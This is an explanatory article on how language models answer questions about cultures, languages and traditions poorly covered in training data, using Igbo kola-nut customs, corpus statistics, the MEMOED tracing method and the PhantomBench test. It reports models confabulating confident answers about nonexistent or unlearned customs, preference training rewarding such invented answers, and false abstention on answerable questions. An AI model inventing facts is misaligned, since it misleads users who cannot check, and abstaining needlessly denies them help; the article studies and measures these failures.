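# What language models do where their training data is silent: cultures, languages and moral traditions poorly represented online

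## What a training corpus leaves out and how a model can respond

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, the training corpus, most of which usually comes from the web. The web has detailed material on some peoples, including their recipes and court rulings, but only a handful of pages on others, or only pages that visitors wrote. *Corpus silence* means that the corpus contains little or nothing about a matter, or only what outsiders wrote about it. *Coverage* is the amount of relevant text in the corpus. People ask models about both well-covered and poorly covered matters, and the model nearly always produces a response.

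Among the Igbo, a people of south-eastern Nigeria whose language has roughly 30 million speakers, a host welcomes a guest with a kola nut, *ọjị*, the bitter seed of a West African tree. The eldest man present blesses the nut, someone breaks it along its natural seams, and the company shares the lobes. The number of lobes has a meaning. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) asks several models what five lobes mean. According to *Appraisal of Ọjị as the Epicenter of Hospitality in Igbo Cosmology* (Kanu and Ogbunkwu, 2024), a nut with five lobes is *ọjị ọmụmụ*, the kola nut of procreation, and promises children, wealth, protection and good luck. Newly married couples, expectant mothers and farmers who have just planted like to eat it.

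Other Igbo accounts agree on the main point. Eze (2022), a traditional ruler from Nsukka, adds abundant harvests in *The Cosmology of Kola Nut (Oji-Igbo)*, and Okoloye and Enemuo (2019) add the idea that there is power in numbers in *Symbolic Importance of Kola Nut in Igbo World-View*. The accounts differ on other nuts. Eze writes that people throw away a "dumb" nut, one that does not divide, because it belongs to the spirits, but Okoloye and Enemuo report that pregnant women eat it. So a good answer sometimes needs to include the place where a custom is practiced. All of these accounts are in English and online, so this is a fairly mild case of silence, in which the information takes up a few pages among trillions of words.

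A model that has not learned the content of those pages can still produce a fluent, specific answer. It might write that the five lobes stand for the five clans that founded the village, and that the youngest guest must take the last one. (This custom is invented for the example and does not appear in the Igbo accounts.) Producing such a fabricated answer is called *confabulation*, though many researchers call it hallucination.

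The model can instead answer a question about Igbo culture with the facts, norms or values of a better-documented culture, a *dominant-culture default*. It might describe the kola nut as a snack and say that the number of pieces only determines how many guests get one. The borrowed culture need not be Western. Uzor and colleagues included Yoruba and Hausa customs, and generalities about Africa as a whole, among the wrong options in their multiple-choice questions. A Hausa answer would be about the wrong species, since the nut that Nigerians associate with the Hausa is a different one, and Okoloye and Enemuo write that it has no place in Igbo ritual.

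The remaining possibility is *abstention*, where the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. This is the honest response to a real gap, but a model may also abstain on a question it could have answered correctly, which is called *false abstention*.

A reader who knows nothing of Igbo custom cannot tell the invented clans from real ones, so telling the responses apart requires particular kinds of questions. A *natively sourced question* is one that members of the culture wrote, not a translation of another culture's test. A *phantom item* asks about something plausible that does not exist, such as a kola ritual with a made-up name, so any substantive answer must be confabulation.

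### How training shapes the answer

Developers begin with *pretraining*, by far the largest stage of training. Software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token given the ones before it. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This lowers the loss, which is the average over the corpus of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens). A sentence counts toward that average each time it occurs, whether or not it is true or important to anyone.

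That is most of the reason why models store rare facts poorly. In their survey of the research, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, explain that the expected push a fact gives to the parameters is proportional to its share of the corpus, and that later pushes from commoner text often overwrite it. The model can also lower its loss without learning the fact at all. Suppose a corpus holds three passages on five-lobed kola nuts and three hundred thousand passages in which some ceremonial object "symbolises unity". A model that has learned only the general habit of such prose will do well on nearly all of them. Asked about the nut, it continues in the same way. (It might also say "prosperity", which would be half right, and a nuisance for whoever has to grade the answer.)

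How many times a fact must be repeated for a model to learn it depends on the model and the data. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) reports that small models trained partly on web text rarely retained facts that occurred eight times or fewer, but that threshold is specific to those models. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) had already linked correct answers to the number of relevant documents in the corpus, and *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports the same link across languages.

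Repeating a fact in one language may barely help a model answer questions about it in another. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in its bilingual models, which were also small, exposure to a fact in one language was worth only about 1 to 6 per cent of exposure in the language of the question. The paper attributes much of this to vocabulary, because training does little to connect two languages that have separate tokens. If larger models behave at all similarly, a page about kola nuts in Igbo does little to help a model answer a question about them in English, and vice versa. Igbo is probably at a further disadvantage because the software that cuts text into tokens tends to keep common English words whole and break words from thinly documented languages into many fragments.

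A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *fine-tuning*, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples, typically questions paired with good answers, and it learns to reply in a direct, orderly way. If nearly every example contains a confident answer, the model plausibly learns to answer confidently too, even on questions it learned nothing about in pretraining. Fine-tuning is also a poor way to fill gaps in the model's knowledge. According to *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), rare facts stay hard to learn even with extensive fine-tuning.

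The next stage is *preference training*, in which people choose between answers to the same question and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they prefer. Often a second model learns to predict those choices and does most of the scoring. The result depends heavily on who chooses. A rater who has never heard of *ọjị* and compares the story of the five clans with "I don't know" cannot tell that the story is false, and may well prefer it. Preference training can therefore encourage confabulation, but instructions that penalise errors can encourage abstention instead. Badhe and colleagues describe models that hedge or abstain on obscure questions because wrong answers reduce their reward.

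A model can learn an uncommon answer and still rarely or never give it, because the software that picks tokens from the model's probabilities discards improbable ones under common settings. Aeon's *Holes in the web*, an essay by a Cornell researcher who grew up in southern India, gives an example. If 60 per cent of the training text on favourite foods names pizza, 30 per cent pasta and 10 per cent biriyani, a model that answers a hundred times will tend to say pizza more than sixty times and may never say biriyani.

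### Four kinds of silence

The corpus is smaller than the web because developers filter what they collect. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, found that such filters disproportionately remove mentions of marginalised groups. Outsiders can't simply look up what is left. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the company's account of a model from June 2026, describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web information, public and private datasets and synthetic data. Filtering explains only some of the gaps. Many arise in different ways, long before any developer is involved.

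A *low-resource language* is one with little digital text, however many people speak it. Tamil is usually considered one. It has more than 86 million speakers but, by Aeon's figures, accounts for only 0.04 per cent of a large public archive of web pages. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) gives the example of isiZulu, a South African language. If the isiZulu training text has no words for dinosaurs or evolution, a model can hardly support a conversation about biology in isiZulu, even if it can in English. In such cases the gap covers everything that people might discuss in the language, not just their own customs.

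Other knowledge is oral or practical, and nobody has written it down in any language. For centuries the Neeruganti community managed the chain of lakes that supplied Bengaluru with water. Its members controlled the flow, cleared the channels and advised farmers on what to plant given the rains. Aeon reports that people now trying to restore the lakes ask Neeruganti elders for advice, because the knowledge passes by word of mouth. Kannada, the local language, has a long written literature, but training a model on more Kannada text would not necessarily give it this knowledge. Some knowledge of this kind is already lost. An architect in the same essay hoped to learn how to make a type of limestone-based brick, but the last artisan who knew the method died before the architect could learn it.

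A training corpus can also contain only outsiders' descriptions of a tradition. UBC Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* (2025) recounts how researchers, governments and churches gathered material on Indigenous peoples without consent. Publishers and archives later put much of it online, where the software that collects training data can reach it. These documents use the collectors' categories, even where the number of documents suggests decent coverage. Manila Bulletin's *Data sovereignty is youth sovereignty* (2025) complains that sacred songs enter training data labeled "folklore". Missionaries also wrote about Igbo custom, and Kanu and Ogbunkwu cite some of that work alongside Igbo scholars. Without the Igbo scholars, a model could still answer a question about kola nuts fluently and from a real source, but it would be giving a missionary's account.

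Finally, a community may withhold knowledge on purpose. For Indigenous peoples, the relevant principle is Indigenous data sovereignty, which Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organisation, defines as their right to govern, control and protect data about their cultures, lands, languages and bodies. The United Nations (2026) connects it with the right to self-determination in its 2007 declaration on Indigenous peoples. Michael Running Wolf, founder of the non-profit Indigenous in AI, told Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, that such control lets communities protect sacred or deeply sensitive knowledge. In IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence*, Peter-Lucas Jones of the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media compares data to land, saying that a people without control of its data will be landless in the digital world as well.

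A language with little text online has usually been neglected, and its speakers may be glad to see the gap filled. But when a community keeps a ceremony to itself, the missing knowledge is not a defect to repair, because the community was entitled to withhold it and filling the gap would override that decision. A test that marks a model down for abstaining on a question about the ceremony rewards it for leaking or inventing an answer. The community's decision can also be temporary or partial. Manila Bulletin describes the authority to answer "yes, no, or not yet". Te Hiku Media used hours of native speakers' recordings to train a tool that transcribes the Māori language and, as Spotted Elk reports, keeps the recordings on its own platform, so the community gets the tool without handing them over.

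Members of a community can disagree about what to share, and then it isn't obvious whose refusal counts. Some material that a community would never have released is already in the corpora, so a model may be able to recite things it shouldn't. Withheld knowledge and unrecorded knowledge also look identical from the corpus alone, so someone has to ask the community which it is.

### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

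A wrong answer does not prove that the training corpus lacked the right one. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange, although most pumpkins in Japan are green. When they asked explicitly about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, so it had learned the Japanese fact but gave the American one by default.

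*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to distinguish the two cases without examining a model's internals. It counts a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the original source text up to the point where the fact appears. It counts the fact as known only if the model can also answer ordinary questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions. For the kola nut, one could give the model Kanu and Ogbunkwu's passage on lobes, cut off just before the name of the five-lobed nut, and see whether it produces *ọjị ọmụmụ*. One could then ask what five lobes mean and how many lobes the nut of procreation has. If the model completes the passage but fails the questions, it has stored the fact but cannot reliably retrieve it. If it cannot complete the passage, the fact is probably missing.

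Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models of 2025 stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts they were tested on, and that most remaining errors were failures of recall, especially on obscure subjects. These findings should not be extended to the Neeruganti, because developers deliberately include Wikipedia in training data, and errors about facts that no document contained are not failures of recall.

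### Why the responses need different remedies

Confabulation means that the model produced an answer without knowledge to support it. *Retrieval* can supply true information by having software find relevant documents when a question is asked and add them to the model's input. Developers can also train the model to abstain. *Continued pretraining*, the further training of a finished base model on a large body of new text, may teach it about kola nuts, but the model would presumably still invent answers about whatever the new text leaves out.

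Training a model to abstain is less promising against a dominant-culture default, because the model already has a well-supported answer, such as "orange" for the color of a pumpkin. If the model has also learned the local fact, it doesn't need more text. Naming the culture in the question helps, as does preference training in which members of that culture choose the better answers. If the model hasn't learned the fact, it first needs text that contains it, because a reminder that the guest is in an Igbo house cannot produce a meaning the model never learned.

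When a model abstains, developers need to find out whether it could have answered. If it could, its training has made it too cautious, and adding documents would not help. If it lacked the knowledge, the remedy depends on why. Retrieval cannot find what nobody has written down, so someone would have to sit down with the Neeruganti elders and, if they agree, record their advice. If only outsiders have written about a tradition, retrieval would return only their accounts. If a community has chosen to keep its knowledge to itself, "I don't know" is already a good answer, and the most a developer might add is a pointer to the people who can decide whether to say more.

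## Measuring whether a corpus covers a culture, language or tradition

Choosing among these remedies requires some idea of how much the corpus contains on the subject, and a corpus of trillions of words is too large to read. The usual method is to look up published statistics on languages, then count names and phrases in a publicly searchable corpus, and finally trace whether its documents link a particular thing to a particular culture. The statistics take minutes to look up, but tracing takes far more work and is possible only for models whose training corpus is public.

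### Shares of the web

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, copies a large sample of the web every month or so and gives the copies away. Many training corpora start from its archive. It uses a program called CLD2 to estimate the main language of each page, from a list of 160, and publishes the percentage of pages in each language. In the July 2026 crawl, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026), English accounted for 40.6 per cent of pages, Turkish 1.3, Persian 0.7 and Arabic 0.65.

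These percentages mean little without the number of speakers for comparison. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), which uses a slightly earlier crawl, gives English 42.1 per cent of pages and 18.5 per cent of the world's speakers, and Arabic 0.7 per cent of pages and 4.1 per cent of speakers. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists both quantities for 30 languages, with page shares from the March 2026 crawl. The last column of the selection below shows each language's share of pages divided by its number of speakers, scaled so that English is 1.

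| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Pages per speaker (English = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 | 3.8 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049 | 2.4 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 1.6 |
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06 | 1 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 0.02 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

Icelandic has roughly 180 times as many pages per speaker as Tamil. A chart in the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) similarly shows that the languages of low- and middle-income countries have few web addresses for their number of speakers, even when those speakers number in the hundreds of millions. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the World Bank's development atlas (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026), reports that English also supplies a disproportionate share of the high-quality text.

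The World Bank puts English at nearly half of all web addresses, well above Common Crawl's figure. Discrepancies of this size are normal because the surveys count different things. W3Techs, which counts whole websites, had English at 49.6 per cent in July 2026. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* warns that neither W3Techs' figure nor Common Crawl's counts tokens, which are what a model trains on. Common Crawl also samples only part of the web, and it has acknowledged that its data has always been biased towards English.

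Still, a language's share of pages is a decent guide to how well models handle it. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, then scored how much of the meaning survived. The scores correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of the language's share, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 per cent went with about as much improvement as a rise from 1 to 10 per cent. The penalty for low-resource languages has been shrinking with successive model releases. The number of speakers is a poor substitute for share of pages. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* that speaker numbers explain only about 30 per cent of the variation in how many models developers have published for each language on the sharing site Hugging Face. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, had as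 many models as Igbo, which is spoken by tens of millions.

Language share is a much worse guide to how well a corpus covers a culture. Burkert and colleagues attribute Tagalog's tiny share to the Philippine web being mostly in English, so Filipino customs may be far better covered than the table suggests. The Igbo accounts of the kola nut are also in English, so Igbo's share of the crawl includes none of them. Common Crawl also sorts pages by continent, using the country endings of web addresses, such as .ng for Nigeria. This is a slightly better measure of cultural coverage, but it cannot place .com or .net addresses, which a Lagos newspaper may well use.

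### Counting documents

One has to search a corpus to learn whether it mentions the kola nut at all. This is possible with Dolma, a public corpus of three trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI assembled to train its OLMo models. Infini-gram, a search tool that Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released in 2024, counts exactly how many times a phrase occurs in Dolma. It uses a list of every position in the corpus, sorted in advance by the text that begins there. All occurrences of "kola nut" are therefore next to each other in the list, and the software only has to find the first and the last to count them. A count of zero can confirm that a phantom item is absent from Dolma.

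A page that contains "kola nut" may be about soft drinks, so counting pages that contain the name is a poor measure of how well a corpus covers a particular fact about the nut. Kandpal and colleagues instead counted documents that contain both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used entity linking, in which software matches each name in a text to an entry in a database such as Wikidata, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" are counted as the same person. Counting the two together proved necessary because, among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them no longer correlated with accuracy. To judge how well a corpus covers the meaning of a five-lobed kola nut, one would therefore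 count pages that connect five lobes with procreation, rather than all pages that mention kola.

Kandpal and colleagues' main result is that BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, answered about 25 per cent of trivia questions correctly when the corpus held around ten relevant documents and more than 55 per cent when it held around ten thousand. On a second set of questions, people did best on those with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about obscure things are not simply harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped significantly on the questions that had lost many documents. It barely changed on questions that had only a few to begin with, because the first model had done badly on those as well.

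The link between document count and accuracy has held up since 2022, including across languages, but the figures come from an earlier generation of models. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. Yet the strongest models of 2025, presumably much smaller, already stored nearly all the facts in Calderon and colleagues' test. A low count is still a reason to expect errors, but ten documents no longer implies 25 per cent accuracy.

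Two details of Kandpal and colleagues' method are important for poorly documented cultures. When they read a sample of 300 "relevant" documents, only 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained some. They also discarded every question with no relevant documents, reasonably assuming that the linking software had failed, but those questions are the most important ones to keep when studying what a corpus lacks.

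The linking software is also more likely to fail on these questions, because it can only recognise what its database lists. A custom with no entry would be counted as absent, however often the corpus described it. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) reports that all the people it examined had a name recorded in English, while 18.2 per cent had one in Hindi and 5.1 per cent had one in Swahili.

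### Tracing a thing to a culture

Counting pairs suits questions with a single right answer. A question about what a Nigerian neighbour might eat for dinner has many acceptable answers, so it is more interesting to ask whether the model's answer came from text about Nigeria. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for this called MEMOED, which starts from the model's output and works back to the pretraining documents.

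Researchers gave OLMo-7B, a small 2024 model trained on the Dolma corpus, the start of a sentence about a neighbour of a given nationality and had it fill in what the neighbour was probably eating or wearing. They collected 300 completions per topic for each of 110 cultures and used a second model to pick out the foods and garments.

For each item, MEMOED takes every culture for which OLMo-7B named it and retrieves the documents that mention both. It then decides which of these are *contributory*, meaning that they plausibly taught the model to connect the two. The main test is how prominent the culture is in the document:

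log₂ (mentions of this culture ÷ mentions of all other cultures)

If the score is zero or more, the document counts as long as the item and the culture occur within 2,048 tokens of each other, the length of text that OLMo-7B processes at once. If the score is between −1 and 0, the two must occur within two sentences of each other. Documents with lower scores do not count. For example, a page on jollof rice that mentions Nigeria six times and other countries three times scores 1, so it only has to meet the 2,048-token limit. A page that mentions Nigeria twice and Ghana three times scores about −0.6, so it counts for Nigeria only if "Nigeria" and "jollof" occur within two sentences of each other. A list of the world's rice dishes that mentions Nigeria once and other countries twelve times scores −3.6 and does not count.

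A culture's *contribution score* for an item is the number of contributory documents divided by the number of documents that contain the item. MEMOED then calculates a z-score for each culture for which the model generated the item, which is how many standard deviations the culture's contribution score is above the average for those cultures. If the z-score is at least 2.6, MEMOED classifies the item as memorized for that culture.

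Suppose the model names a dish for 20 cultures. Nineteen have a contribution score of 0.01 and one has 0.20. The average is 0.0195 and the standard deviation is about 0.0414. The culture with the score of 0.20 therefore has a z-score of (0.20 − 0.0195) ÷ 0.0414, or about 4.4, and the dish counts as memorized for that culture.

When one culture stands out and the rest have equal scores, its z equals the square root of the number of other cultures, √19 in this example, whether its score is 0.20 or 0.02. No culture in a group can have a higher z than this. With six or seven cultures, the maximum is about 2.2 or 2.4, which is below the threshold, so no item can qualify even if every document about it links it to one culture. Li and colleagues have a separate rule for items named for five cultures or fewer, which picks the highest-scoring culture if its score is above 1/110, but the rule does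 not cover six or seven. The threshold can also exclude dishes that several cultures share. If three of the 20 cultures had scores of 0.20, each would have a z of only 2.4, and the method would class the dish as memorized for none of them. This could happen to jollof rice, which several West African countries claim.

By this measure, Li and colleagues found that 46 per cent of the distinct foods and 26 per cent of the distinct garments were memorized for some culture. Those figures count each item once, but the model repeated some items constantly. Memorized items made up only about 4 per cent of all its responses on food and less than 1 per cent on clothing. For Mexico, they were about 42 per cent of the food responses, and for Trinidad there were none. Thirteen of the 110 cultures had no memorized food and 65 had no memorized garment. Cultures that Dolma mentions more often generally had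 more of both (rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing).

Most of the remaining output falls under three other types of association. In a *diffuse association*, the model names an item such as chicken or a T-shirt for at least half of the cultures, although the item has no special link to them. These accounted for 79 per cent of food responses and 91 per cent of clothing responses. They are rarely wrong, since people eat chicken nearly everywhere, but they show no knowledge of the culture. Frequency seems to drive them, since almost all the diffuse garments occurred at least a thousand times as often in Dolma as the memorized ones.

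*Cross-culture generalisation* occurs when a model attributes an item it memorized for one culture to another, such as describing a Korean neighbour as wearing a kimono. The more documents about clothing or food mentioned a culture, the more often its items turned up in answers about other cultures (correlations of 0.76 for clothing and 0.72 for food). The items often came from a nearby country rather than a Western one. OLMo-7B named Brazilian churrasco for Chile, and about 6 per cent of its responses for Saudi Arabia contained items memorized for Iran. Li and colleagues suspect that this happens because the two cultures appear together in documents on a common theme. For example, documents that mentioned the kimono, Japan and South Korea together tended to be about Asian fashion, art and weddings.

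The last type is *weak association generalisation*, in which the model produces a vaguer version of something it has memorized, such as "robe" from "kimono". To detect this, Li and colleagues asked a version of the model to define each memorized item and looked for the vague terms in its definitions. They consider this a fairly good outcome because the answer is at least related to something the model learned.

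As a check, they asked people born in eight of the cultures whether the items were typical. These judgements agreed fairly well with MEMOED on clothing (a score of 0.85 out of 1) and less well on food (0.67). But the annotators all lived in the United States, and they could include only cultures with enough annotators. The eight were mostly large ones such as India, China and Mexico. Nobody has checked the method this way for the cultures where the model had memorized nothing. Each of the 110 cultures is a country or territory, so "Nigeria" covers the Igbo, the Yoruba and the Hausa.

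### Where the counts mislead

For models with closed corpora, including the most widely used ones, the best available substitute is to count documents in an open corpus such as Dolma and assume that the closed one is similar. Kandpal and colleagues provide some support for this assumption. They compared five corpora, collected in different ways, and found that the number of relevant documents for each trivia question was highly consistent among them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. But they tested only English texts and trivia questions. A developer who has licensed a Nigerian publisher's archive could have far more on Igbo custom than Dolma does, so a count of zero in Dolma is only weak evidence about a model trained on a different corpus.

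Spelling causes trouble even in an open corpus, because an exact search finds only what one types. Kanu and Ogbunkwu write *ọjị*, but the title of Eze's essay has "Oji". A search for *ọjị* misses that title, while searching for "Oji" also returns results about a district of Tokyo. Computers can also store the dotted letters in two ways that look identical on screen but do not match in a search. Many speakers of Indian languages type them in Latin letters, as Badhe and colleagues note, so a search in Tamil script misses some of what Tamils write. Anyone counting needs a list of variants from someone who reads the language, and should probably treat the total as a minimum.

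Language statistics depend on software that often gets the language wrong. The world has more than 7,000 languages and CLD2 can identify 160, so it cannot correctly label a page in any of the others. Burkert and colleagues warn that CLD2's counts are probably too low for languages in non-Latin scripts. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, had volunteers label lines of real web text in 109 languages and tested eight popular detectors on them. They concluded that earlier tests, which mostly use clean text, overestimate how accurate detectors are on web text in many languages. While preparing their data, they used a tool to remove stray English lines, but it misjudged so much Nigerian Pidgin, Irish and Shona that they had to exempt those languages from it. The volunteers saw only pages that an existing detector had picked out, so this test may still overestimate the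 detectors' accuracy.

The errors also affect what kind of text ends up in a corpus. For most rare languages, the only sizeable body of text for training a language detector is religious, mainly Bible translations. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite evidence that GlotLID, a widely used detector, is biased towards religious text when it sorts web pages, so a corpus of reasonable size may be mostly scripture. Better detectors are on the way for some languages. TechAfrica News (2026) reports that CommonLingua, an open detector built for African languages, was released in April.

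Filtering can then remove pages that the crawl and the detector both handled correctly. Developers drop pages that look like junk, judging mostly by statistics. *DCAD-2000* (2025), a corpus in more than 2,000 languages, uses eight for each document, including the detector's confidence, the repetition of words, the proportion of special characters, and perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is according to a language model. Good local writing could fail such tests. A praise song could be dropped because it repeats its lines. A filter tuned on English may count too many special characters in Igbo written with all its dots and tone marks, and a model trained on little Igbo will assign a low probability even to elegant Igbo.

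Some developers try to allow for this. FineWeb-2, a large multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, uses filter thresholds tuned for more than a thousand languages. It is hard to say how much local text filters still discard. Stranisci and colleagues' results for marginalised groups suggest that the loss is real, and ElephantBench, built from text that a quality filter scores low, tests what models know of such material. Anyone with both the raw crawl and the finished corpus can measure the loss directly by counting the same names in each.

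Finally, a corpus may hold plenty of text in a people's language, or about them, but little of what they know. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supplied 17.8 per cent of FineWeb-2's pages in Uyghur, the language of a mainly Muslim people in north-western China. The share was 8.3 per cent for Turkmen and 1 per cent for Russian. State news can teach a model Uyghur grammar, but is unlikely to teach it how Uyghur families mourn or settle a quarrel. MEMOED can miss this gap because it counts a missionary's description of a ceremony as a contributory document, just as it would an elder's.

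Someone who knows the culture therefore has to read a sample of the documents. They could sort the pages as Kandpal and colleagues did, by whether each one held enough information to answer the question, only some, or none, and also note whether the writer belonged to the community. For the five-lobed kola nut there may be only a few dozen pages, which an Igbo reader could sort in an afternoon.

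## Testing which of the three responses a model gives

If a corpus holds only a few dozen pages on five-lobed kola nuts, a model trained on it will probably answer questions about them badly, but we can't tell from the page count whether it will invent a meaning, describe another people's custom or admit that it does not know. A test that can separate these responses needs questions about real customs, phantom items (customs that don't exist), and control questions about matters the corpus covers well. Answers about real customs show how often the model is right and what mistakes it makes. Phantom items reveal confabulation without an answer key, because any description the model gives of them is invented. Without the controls, a model that declined every question would seem honest about what it doesn't know.

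### Writing questions about real customs

The Igbo test by Uzor and colleagues is a good example to follow. It has 296 questions about kinship, festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and etiquette, each in English and in Igbo. The team wrote them from community sources instead of scraping web pages, which makes the material less likely to be in a model's training data. Native speakers then checked every question. Many of the questions are about reasons. Answering one about why a family may bury a child without mourning rites takes some understanding of *ogbanje*, children who are believed to die and be reborn to the same mother repeatedly.

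Web pages are a poor source of questions for another reason. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, argue that datasets mined from online talk about cultures mostly record stereotypes. Such text contains what its writers think of a group, perhaps after culture shock, and leaves out whatever nobody remarks on. For example, people still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in terms that grew out of the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in hospitals and universities. A question based on those descriptions would test whether a model knows Pittsburgh's reputation.

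Translating an existing test is cheaper, but an American exam translated into Igbo still covers American subjects. Filling in a template for each country can produce questions about customs that don't exist there. Uzor and colleagues found the question "What is the main dish for Thanksgiving in Northern Nigeria?" in BLEnD, a 2024 collection about everyday life, along with one about Halloween there. They say that neither practice exists in these communities. Both questions would make good phantom items if the answer key gave credit for pointing this out.

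Uzor and colleagues asked the models each question twice, once as multiple choice with four options and once as an open question to be answered in two to four sentences. The open form is closer to how people use models, and much harder, since a model can often pick out a right answer that it cannot produce. The multiple-choice form is useful mainly because each wrong option belongs to a single category, so a wrong choice shows what kind of mistake the model made.

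| Category of wrong option | What it puts in place of the Igbo answer | Number of options |
|---|---|---|
| Western default | Western assumptions, such as individualism | 292 |
| Shallow description | The surface of the custom without its meaning | 256 |
| Neighbouring people | A Yoruba or Hausa custom | 174 |
| Pan-African generalisation | A broad stereotype of Africa | 166 |

One question is about the proverb *E kechaa n'obi eke na mkpuke*, which means that people share resources first across the extended family and then within the nuclear family. The Western option is to give each person an equal portion regardless of family hierarchy.

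Some categories of wrong answer appear among the options more often than others. A model that picked among the wrong options at random would choose a Western default 33 per cent of the time and a pan-African generalisation only 19 per cent. A fair comparison therefore divides the number of times the model chose each category by the number of times it was offered. When Uzor and colleagues shuffled the order of the options, four of the eight models did significantly worse, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it is safer to ask each question several times in different orders. A multiple-choice question also needs an "I don't know" option, or the model has no way to abstain.

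Some teams look for questions that models get wrong. *TALES* (2025) turned errors that annotators had marked in model-written stories into questions. Reviewers then checked that each question was valid, had one unambiguous answer, contained a cultural element and came with the right answer. For *Beyond Fluency*, a test of Saudi dialect, Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026) tried each draft question on a model and revised or dropped it if the model answered perfectly. Choosing questions this way saves effort and helps to separate good models from better ones, but it makes all of them score lower than they would on an ordinary sample of questions.

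### Phantom items and PhantomBench

The largest phantom test so far is *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), which contains 62,411 invented concepts. Of these, 36,901 are terms, mostly medical. *PHANTOMBENCH* created them by splicing parts of real words together and swapping the results into real phrases, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". The other 25,510 are names of events, creative works and places, made by attaching a rarer word or phrase to a common pattern from real names, as in "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". It then used infini-gram to search Dolma for each candidate in four styles of capitalisation, and discarded any that occurred.

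Jung and Gonen asked models whether each concept existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each response was an abstention. Abstentions included responses that expressed doubt, pointed out a problem with the question, asked for context, or answered a corrected version of the question. Their "hallucination rate" is the share of all responses that are not abstentions, which makes sense when every concept is fake.

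Six widely used open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, released between 2024 and 2025, were tested on the whole set. They treated the concept as real in 16.2 per cent of cases when asked whether it existed, but in 33.4 per cent when asked what it meant, probably because the second question presupposes that it exists. Averaged over all four questions, the rate was 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. For festivals, the category closest to the subject of culture, the six models' average rose from 19 per cent on the existence question to 42 per cent on the meaning question.

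Jung and Gonen also tried 15 other models on parts of the set, none of them newer than 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 2.8 per cent of invented terms when asked whether they existed, but explained the meaning of 35 per cent. Larger models did not reliably do better. Llama 3 70B explained 51 per cent of the terms, about twice as many as the 8-billion-parameter version. Specialist training had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma was fooled by 47 per cent of the invented medical terms, compared with 90 per cent for the general model, while a legal version of Mistral was fooled by 90 per cent of the legal ones, compared with 64 per cent for the general model.

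The test asks about invented things, such as the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival, so it is useful only if it predicts behaviour on real but obscure matters. Jung and Gonen collected rare concepts, with at most 15 matches in Dolma, and common ones, with at least 500, then compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept. Abstention on phantom items correlated at 0.755 with abstention on rare concepts, but at only 0.322 with abstention on common ones. Phantom items are therefore a decent guide to how readily a model will abstain when asked about something like the five-lobed kola nut. They cannot predict how often it will be right, because the answers it does give about rare customs may be correct.

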